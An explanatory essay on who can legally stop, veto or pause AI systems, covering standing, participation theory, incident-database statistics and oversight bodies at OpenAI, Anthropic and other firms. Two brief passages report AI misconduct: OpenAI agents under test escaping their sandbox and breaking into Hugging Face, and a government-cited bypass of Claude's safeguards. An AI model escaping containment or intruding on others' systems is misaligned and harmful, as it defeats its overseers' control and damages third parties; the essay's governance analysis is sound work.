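# Who can stop an AI system: veto rights and legal standing for affected people and outside bodies

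## What a right to stop an AI system consists of

Banks use AI systems to decide on loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and public agencies use them to select benefit claims for investigation. Ethics boards, consultants, advocacy groups and sometimes the people affected can comment on these systems, but far fewer people can make one stop. A *stop right* is a power, enforceable against the operator, to block, pause or end the use of a system. An operator who carries on regardless breaks the law or a binding agreement. Such rights are common in aviation and heavy industry but seem to be rare for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) found no stop at all in roughly eighty percent of recorded incidents of AI harm.

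In an invented city, the welfare department buys software that scores every benefit claimant from 0 to 100 for likely fraud. Claims that score above 70 go to an investigator, and payment waits until the investigator has finished. The software company is the *provider* and the department is the *deployer*. The claimants are *affected parties* because they bear the system's effects but do not control it. A panel of nine people, including four claimants and a statistician, reviews the software. The panel is doing *advisory review* if the department may lawfully ignore its conclusion, and it holds a *veto* if the department needs its consent before scoring anyone. A veto is a stop right that works by refusing consent. Other stop rights apply to a system that is already running, as when a court orders the department to switch it off.

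*Standing* is the legal right to bring a matter before a court or agency and have it decided. A claimant whose payment the department has held back probably has standing over her own claim. Whether a claimants' union could challenge the scoring as a whole depends on legal tests that vary by country. *External standing* is standing, or an equivalent right to start a binding procedure, held by someone outside the organisation that builds or runs the system.

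### Off-switches and appeals

A right to stop an AI system is separate from the technical ability to switch it off. The welfare department's database administrator can disconnect the scoring software from the claims file in under a minute, but she isn't entitled to do so against her manager's wishes. The panel might be entitled to stop the software but not have the password. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and it obliges deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think poses a risk. As Perez points out, it does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence.

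A switch can also be too crude for the order it has to carry out. On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic had no way of sorting its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez uses the episode to separate four dimensions of stopping:

- *Technical affordances*: what it is physically possible to interrupt, where, how fast, and with what collateral harm.
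- *Interruption authority*: who may stop what, and against whose objection.
- *Epistemic triggers*: what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- *Epistemic standing*: whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or disputing one. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with standing in court.)

Anthropic could stop the models by cutting access, but most other points were in dispute. The government pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that a power to block unsafe models should rest on a transparent statutory process.

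Appeals can be mistaken for a right to stop a system because they have legal force, but a successful appeal may change only one decision. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan, and she shows that it got her income wrong. The bank reverses the refusal, but the software goes on assessing everyone else as before. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability in this narrow way, as a layperson's ability to get a past decision about them altered, and distinguishes it from whether anyone should be using the model on a whole population. Her appeal may depend on her payslips, while a challenge to the model's use may require error rates across thousands of applicants. Some scholars use "contestability" for both, so it is worth asking what the person contesting can actually change. They may be unable to change even one decision. *Beyond Explanation*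 (2026) observes that a refused loan applicant can receive a perfect explanation and still have no means of challenging whether the refusal was correct.

Even many successful appeals do not add up to a power to stop an AI system, because the organisation using it can choose to put up with them. People interviewed about public-sector AI for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) thought individual challenges mostly serve the individual and have less potential to change the system, particularly when the system's purpose is to impose sanctions. *Beyond Explanation* argues that challenges reveal defects an organisation would otherwise miss. Forty successful appeals on the same ground might well embarrass the invented city into switching its software off, but the decision would still be the city's.

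### Consultation without power

Town planners argued about how much power affected people should have long before anyone raised the question about AI. Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, looked at how American cities involved poor residents in federal anti-poverty and urban renewal schemes, one of which she had worked on as a government adviser. She sorted what she found into eight rungs. She counted the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as no participation at all, and the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. Citizens began to hold power at the sixth rung, partnership, and held more at the seventh and eighth, delegated power and citizen control.

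The gap that matters for a stop right is between placation and partnership. On the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder, residents can sit on committees and advise indefinitely, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein dismissed consultation by itself as a "window-dressing ritual" that gives officials evidence that they went through the required motions.

Recent writers on AI mostly place their own field on the same middle rungs. *The urban right to AI* (2026) gives user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as examples, and calls for adding audit rights and pause triggers. A survey of more than 80 papers, cited in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), found that most participatory AI projects only consulted people. A count of papers doesn't establish what cities and companies do in practice, but according to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*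 (2026), the frameworks that guide them call for documentation and impact assessments and rarely contain any mechanism that ties community input to a change in the system.

Arnstein knew that the ladder was crude. Neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and she thought the real world might have 150 rungs. The ladder also ranks people by how far they determine a plan, which is slightly different from a right to stop a system. Someone with a veto can block the department's software but has no say in what the department does instead.

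### One objection before two panels

In the invented city, the panel asks for test results before the launch and gets them. The software would have flagged 12 of every 100 honest claimants in the past records, and 30 of every 100 honest claimants with four or more previous addresses. Many of the people in that second group had been moving between shelters. The panel votes seven to two against using the software and explains why in a letter.

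In the first case, the panel is only advisory. The department thanks the members and drops the address count from the software. The statistician replies that the length of a claimant's current tenancy carries much the same information, so the gap will probably return, and asks for a new test. The department says it will monitor the matter after launch, and it launches in June as planned. The statistician's letter goes into an annex of the city's ethics report. Nobody has broken a rule, and the members can write to the newspapers, but they had no power to stop the launch.

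In a second version of the case, the panel has a veto and nothing else changes. A city ordinance forbids the department to score any live claim without the panel's written consent. The test results, the vote and the letter are the same as before, but the letter now changes what the department is allowed to do. The software stays off after June because an official who ran it would be acting without legal authority. The department can abandon the project, appeal, or try to persuade the panel. It drops the address count, as before. When the statistician raises the tenancy problem, though, the department now has a reason to run the new test, since it won't get consent otherwise. It finds that the gap remains, removes the tenancy variable too, and gets the rate for people with many addresses down to 14 in 100. In November the panel agrees to a six-month trial.

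Amsterdam had something close to the advisory version. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, a participation council of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives concluded in March 2022 that the city should stop work on Slimme Check ("Smart Check"), an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The developers removed some of the variables that worried the council and continued. A 2023 pilot ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In November 2023, the alderman for social affairs ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the elected city council agreed in April 2024.

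The city says citizen participation played a crucial role, and the advice did change the model, but the advice to stop did not lead the city to stop. The alderman made that decision after seeing the pilot's results, and he could lawfully have continued if they had been better. The results themselves are disputed. The city says the model appeared to do better than the old method, while the reporters found that it flagged more people and was no better than caseworkers at identifying the right ones. Stopping also had a drawback, because caseworkers returned to a manual process that, as the Pulitzer Center article notes, the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

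### Six questions

"The panel must consent" is a short clause, and a department that resents it has plenty of ways round it. How much the clause is worth depends on the answers to six questions:

1. Who holds the right?
2. What evidence triggers it?
3. What exactly halts?
4. Does the system stay off while someone decides an objection to it?
5. Who may override the stop?
6. What permits a restart?

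Perez's four dimensions relate mainly to the first three questions and the fifth. A bad answer to any one of the six can reduce the veto to advice.

**The holder.** A deployer that can replace or dissolve a panel can get around its veto. Suppose the mayor appoints the panel and can dismiss it. If the panel refuses consent in March, the mayor can replace four members in April and get consent from the new panel in May. Arnstein described a milder form of this, in which officials put a few hand-picked "worthy" poor on a board with no constituency behind them and then outvoted them. Amsterdam discontinued its participation council as of 2024, though the city's account does not connect this with the council's advice on the algorithm.

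**The trigger.** *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto over military and other abusive uses of AI research that its holders could use only at thresholds fixed in advance, with an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation. The thresholds guard against arbitrary refusals, but a badly chosen one can leave the holder unable to refuse. If the ordinance lets the panel refuse only on proof of unlawful discrimination, and only the department has the data that could prove it, the department can prevent a refusal by withholding the data.

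The effect of a right to stop an AI system depends on what the stop covers. If a panel's refusal names version 2.1 of the software, the provider can release version 2.2. Or a system's scoring may end while the 300 investigations it prompted continue. An American case shows how narrowly a court may read a stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and a district court barred it from enforcing the suspension. The department withdrew the suspension and issued a new one with the same effect. The district court found the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed, holding, as Perez recounts, that the injunction covered only the order it named.

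**Suspensive effect** is the legal term for a rule that keeps an activity halted until someone has decided the objection to it. Suppose the ordinance treats the panel's refusal as an objection that a city tribunal must decide, and the tribunal takes fourteen months. Without suspensive effect, the software keeps running and, at 2,000 claims a month, scores 28,000 claims before the tribunal decides whether it should have scored any. The rule would hardly matter if the tribunal took only two days.

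**Override.** The drilling case began when a judge overrode a regulator's stop. A higher body can also hold its own veto without cancelling the one below it. In Philadelphia, one of Arnstein's cases, residents forced the city to give them five of the eleven seats on a planning committee, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. Federal law still gave the council a final veto over the plan, and the residents were counting on neighbourhood support to bargain with it. An override can be justified, because a panel of nine can be wrong, but it becomes a problem when nothing discourages its use. If the head of the welfare department bought the software and may set aside a refusal "in the public interest", that same official makes the final decision.

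**Restart.** In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without setting a date for its return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before it flew again. Perez looked for comparable rules in forty AI governance instruments. Seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, but none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. If the invented city's ordinance let the panel halt the running software but did not cover restarts, the department could switch the software off on Monday, announce on Thursday that it had fixed the problem, and have the scores running again by the weekend.

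## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

Perez's figure, that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of incidents, comes from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports, then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213.

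Perez does not count as a stop an apology, an internal review, a later patch, a lawsuit, or the withdrawal of a system after the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop, so the incident is one of the 972. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. It is hard to see what separates the two cases, and someone asking whether a dangerous system can be taken out of use would probably count both.

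The 80 percent also doesn't measure how often people needed a stop and failed to get one, because some harms are over in seconds and others call for a repair. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a separate coding of 1,060 AI incidents, found technical changes to the system in 112 of them. The database probably misses many cases in which somebody quietly switched a system off before it hurt anyone, which would make stops look rarer than they are. This bias may be partly offset because operators face more pressure to act when a harm makes headlines. The record of what operators did is also thin. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed every incident in the same database that had a tagged public response from the organisation allegedly responsible, and there were only 48.

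The figure is fairly reliable as a description of the database, though. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 percent of the retained incidents. Most incidents involve no stop, so two coders would often agree by chance, and the models scored only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Perez resolved the remaining disagreements by assuming that a stop had occurred, and resolving them the other way raises the no-stop share to about 86 percent. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, it is 83 percent. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

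### Who did the stopping

Something did interrupt the system in the other 241 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 |
|---|---|---|
| A private institution, such as the developer | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency or other executive body | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| An infrastructure provider, such as a platform or cloud host | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

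The largest group of stops does not depend on any outsider's right. Microsoft, for example, used its ordinary control over its own product when it took its Tay chatbot offline in 2016, within a day of the chatbot's first racist posts. Infrastructure providers are outsiders in some sense, but they are companies with their own terms and interests, and a person harmed by the system may have no way to make them act. Courts and agencies together made 99 of the 241 stops (41 percent), which is only 8 percent of all the incidents. Of the 41 court stops, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights claims, and 13 on private law, such as contract and tort.

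These figures show who carried out each stop but not who pressed for it, because Perez did not score that question separately. Some of the 76 private withdrawals may have followed public outrage or a regulator's threat. A stop can also fit more than one category. OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, but an order from the national data protection authority compelled it to. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) puts that episode in a category for pauses confined to one region or context, separate from the withdrawal of a system. Perez's five categories do not record how widely a stop applied.

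At least one of the court stops came late. Australia's "robodebt" scheme sent benefit recipients automated debt notices, many of them wrong. In 2019 a court set aside one of those debts, and Perez counts the ruling as a judicial stop, although the government had already given up the method.

### What was missing

Perez classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents that were not stopped, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the technology or the legal authority to require its use did not exist. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it in court, but those courts let it continue and no other body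 intervened.

The models agreed on feasibility in only 60 percent of incidents. They often disagreed about operators who could have switched off their own system but had no duty to do so. One model might call that stop available but unused, while the other might call it absent because nobody could compel it. The models split in this way on 273 of the 972 cases, and where no other rule applied, Perez treated the stop as available but unused. The 632 would be larger without that choice. The choice matters less for the question of who can stop a system, because the decision belonged to the operator under either label.

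A more serious problem is the treatment of deepfakes. Perez automatically counts harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main things missing are a duty to take the content down and a remedy that works across borders. Perez tested the effect of this rule by reclassifying as technical the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement, which lowers the legal share from 80 to 68 percent. But the models had already been applying the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Excluding all 249 leaves 257 legal gaps out of 383, or about two-thirds. Counting them as technical gives 257 out of 632, or 41 percent. Most gaps are therefore still legal if deepfakes are excluded, but not if the main obstacle to stopping them is the lack of a reliable way to screen such content before it spreads, and Perez states in the coding rules that no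 reliable way exists.

The pattern also reverses for physical harms and for *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal over several steps and act on the world with little supervision, as self-driving cars do.

| Where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
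| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The numbers at the bottom are small, and Perez had not planned this comparison in advance. The physical cases also vary. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots and similar programs, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, while 15 involved vehicles and nine involved robots. Still, the reversal makes sense. A legal right to halt the mall's robot would not have helped the child if the robot couldn't detect her in time, but a right to keep it off the floor the following week would not need any new technology.

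Agentic systems were nonetheless stopped more often than others, in 32 percent of incidents against 18 percent for non-agentic ones. Perez can't say whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous, and the models were less consistent in judging autonomy than in judging what had stopped a system. Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems. The data end before July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face ended the intrusion with its own security measures before it knew where the agents came from. As an affected party, it stopped a system by defending its own computers rather than by exercising a right against OpenAI.

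### Laws that require a stop

Seven of the forty governance instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Three of these (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older Korean act) provide for stopping a system while it is running, and the EU's act makes private parties such as the deployer responsible for doing so. The other four use means such as suspending a service or revoking a licence. In Perez's table of provisions, every binding power or duty belongs to a company or a public authority, and none to the people affected.

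Seven out of forty is a harsh count, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that closely resemble one another, and about ten are principles, standards or company commitments with no legal force. Perez also left out laws on activities where AI is now used, such as vehicle codes and employment-discrimination law, and some of the stops in the incident data relied on such laws. California could halt driverless testing by the company Pony.ai in 2021 because the testing required a permit. In 2020 an Italian court ruled that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders discriminated unlawfully and that the company had to change it. A country with no AI-specific stop provision may therefore still have several ways to stop an AI system, though each works only if an older law covers that system.

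### Cancelled and abandoned systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) started with stopped systems in *Automating Public Services*, whereas Perez started with harms and checked whether the systems were stopped. Working for the Data Justice Lab, a research group, they found 61 automated systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned, or that a supplier had withdrawn. They did most of the research in 2020, using experts' suggestions and keyword searches. Their list can't show how often public bodies cancel automated systems, because it includes only those that were stopped, but it does show the circumstances of those decisions.

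Of the 61 cases, 31 were systems stopped while in use, 18 were advance bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, and 12 were systems stopped in development or after a pilot. Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so the counts overlap. The most common factor was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical reporting in 24, legal action in 19 and a critical government review in 12.

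In nine of the 19 "legal action" cases, city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning by civil society groups. The other ten were legal challenges, most of them brought by people the systems had harmed and by organisations such as unions and civil liberties groups. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the system ended before a court could review it. These challengers had external standing, which sometimes worked but could be slow. Robodebt ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

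*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms in areas including hiring, benefits, policing and social media. Twenty-four of the systems had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. The researchers chose cases for variety and good documentation, and they counted a system as abandoned if even one of its users dropped it, so these figures don't show how often campaigns succeed. In most of the 24 cases, the organisation that built or used the system chose to end it, which fits Perez's finding that private withdrawals are the most common kind of stop.

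Affected people and their allies mostly supplied evidence and pressure. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive at the association accused her of lying, the post spread widely, and two days later the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. The activist had no right to stop the chatbot, but she got a result much faster than anyone in the study who went through courts or agencies, where ending a system often took years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement.

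Publicity works less well for people who don't know a system exists. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were stopped sooner than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people. Pittsburgh tested a crime-prediction algorithm for more than a year before the public learned of it. Missouri, by contrast, published its new formula for home-care eligibility before using it. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated its effect on 1,200 patients by filling in assessments, and outside researchers found that it would severely cut care for a large group of residents.

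Even a successful campaign may stop less than it appears to. Most owners who abandoned a system already in use left its earlier decisions standing, so rejected job applicants were not reconsidered. Suppliers could also continue doing business elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime-prediction product, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police-technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and was still maintaining versions of the software when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

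## What review bodies at AI companies can block

Private institutions such as developers made more of the stops in Perez's incident data than any other group. Within a company, management normally decides whether to stop a system. Some AI companies have also set up committees or trusts that can hold a model back, and have published policies on which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to build or release without extra safeguards. These arrangements make up a company's *internal program* for reviewing its AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs include a few real vetoes, but users and outside groups cannot trigger them.

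### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. It now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors. Its own board has a Safety and Security Committee that reviews major model releases.

The committee's powers gained some legal backing when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The for-profit company must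 also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases.

The committee can refuse a model on unusually broad grounds. It doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, and it can refuse one that the internal Safety Advisory Group has passed. That group assesses whether a model has reached a risk threshold and makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025).

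The committee's power to stop anything other than a release is less clear. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", which could include training runs and internal tests. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security action. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that have followed the restructuring, concludes that the public doesn't know what the committee's approval rights are in practice.

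The people who hold the veto are also close to the company. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the for-profit company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and after ten months it had not named one. The committee's members work part-time, and the advocacy groups found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff.

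It is debatable who could override the committee. Under the memorandum, the committee will keep its power to halt releases, but OpenAI only has to give California's attorney general advance notice of "material changes" to the committee's authority. If the nonprofit's board reduced that authority, a court might have to decide whether notice was enough.

Only OpenAI and California's attorney general are parties to the memorandum, and they must take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general could presumably sue if OpenAI ignored the committee, but the terms don't let him order a halt that the committee has declined to order. Users, employees and outside groups have no right to make the committee open a review. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her department identifies as "all of humanity", but being a beneficiary doesn't give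 anyone the right to start a review.

### How OpenAI's controls have worked in practice

The best evidence that the committee's veto works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. This suggests that a release waits until the committee decides, as suspensive effect would require. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and there is no public example of the committee insisting on a delay when the company wanted to go ahead.

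OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a veto over releases would not have stopped them. *Not For Private Gain* identifies several points at which OpenAI could have stopped the test. On June 27, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later, and the break-in followed. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but not whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

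A month later, OpenAI paused some of its own training and testing as a model called Astra approached a "critical" level of capability in cyber operations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release, calls for a halt to further development once a model reaches that level in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, or AI research. On August 18, OpenAI announced new safeguards and said it would slow its training while it updated the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

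OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for critical models to the framework before any model reached that level. By September it had classified Astra as critical in cyber operations but still hadn't published those safeguards. *Not For Private Gain* lists the measures OpenAI used for Astra, including isolated test environments and restricted network access, and describes them as improvised. The measures may have been good, but OpenAI decided when Astra had reached the threshold, how much work to pause and when to resume. Outsiders had no published conditions they could use to check the decision to resume.

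The framework is also mostly a voluntary promise by OpenAI. Under SB 53, its law on advanced AI, California can penalise a company for breaking the safety framework it publishes to comply with the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, narrower document for that purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework. According to *Not For Private Gain*, this document leaves out the commitment to stop developing a critical model and mostly covers models released outside the company.

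Outsiders can complain that a company has broken such a law, but a complaint doesn't delay the release. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. California's attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Anthropic's policy and its Trust

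The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's own experts write the report, and then "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The RSO, or Responsible Scaling Officer, is an employee who also approves individual development and deployment decisions.

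Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if it saw AI double the pace of AI progress or expected it to. Both tests involve a good deal of judgement, and Anthropic revised the second in April and July 2026 because it was hard to define.

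The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to provide a check from outside management. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, according to Anthropic's description of the arrangements, and they choose their own successors. In October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the chair was Neil Shah, a global health specialist. The Trust has a different amount of power over each kind of decision:

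| Decision | Who makes it | What the Trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's risks are acceptable | CEO and RSO | Learn of the decision afterwards |
| Whether to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | CEO, RSO and board | Refuse approval |
| Who reviews a Risk Report from outside | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Refuse approval |
| Whether to hold an outside review | Anthropic, in most cases | Require one |
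| Changes to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the CEO and RSO | Give advice |
| Who fills four of the seven board seats | The Trust | Elect and remove directors, with a limit on one seat |

The second row contains the Trust's clearest veto over a safety decision. The policy requires the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if an argument from *marginal risk* "plays a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because rivals' models already create most of it. Nobody outside management has a stated right to decide whether the role was major. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the condition more broadly, as applying when a decision rests partly on marginal risk.

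Timing may weaken this veto further. Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic has already released and some that it uses internally, and the company doesn't issue a report for every release. The Trust might therefore refuse to approve a report on a model that millions of people were already using. The policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw the model, pause the next one or rewrite the report.

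The Trust's control of board seats gives it a slower form of power. If the directors let management release something reckless, the Trust could replace its four directors and gain a board majority willing to intervene. It may also have more direct powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, reported in October that the Trust could block important company decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The blogger loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice would give the Trust time to act through its directors, though acting quickly would be difficult.

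Anthropic's founders can limit the Trust's control. Before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on many shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the board's nominating committee can also reject the Trust's choice for one of the Trust's four seats, or the Trust's removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Three founder-elected directors and one whom the employees prefer would be a majority of the seven-member board, which is presumably why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes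 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### The pause commitment Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The version that took effect on February 24 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It said it worried that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

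Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no rival is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic judges whether either condition holds, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure.

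In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This matters if the people in charge want to stop, but it gives nobody else a way to force a pause. The old commitment was also voluntary, so a user probably couldn't have enforced it either, but it gave staff and critics a fixed promise to hold the company to. Withdrawing that commitment required the board's approval but not the Trust's consent.

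### Outside panels at Google, Axon and Meta

Technology companies tried panels of outsiders before the current frameworks existed. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI, with no power to block a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google could abolish the council without anyone's consent, and did so little more than a week after announcing it.

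The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some success. In 2019 the company accepted its advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against a trial of Taser-armed drones for police. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop attacks in schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations seem to have added pressure that the advice had not, though members who have resigned cannot use that pressure again.

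Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power. It reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can ask the board to take the case, although the board chooses which cases to hear. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust gives affected people a way to request a review. But a successful appeal to the board only restores a post and does not stop the software that ranks and removes everyone's posts. The board can only recommend changes to Meta's general policies, and Meta must reply but may refuse.

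### What employees can hold up

Employees often learn of a problem before any board does. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises to investigate and to protect those who report from retaliation, and a board member can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release while it investigates, even if the report is about a skipped test.

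Staff have also tried to influence the whole industry. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for an international capacity to slow automated AI development deliberately. As Perez notes, the signatories included senior figures such as Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The capacity they called for did not yet exist, and the statement did not commit any company to stop. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories and agreeing on shared checkpoints for capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. By late October, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company accepted the evaluators but would do the rest only if the whole industry took part.

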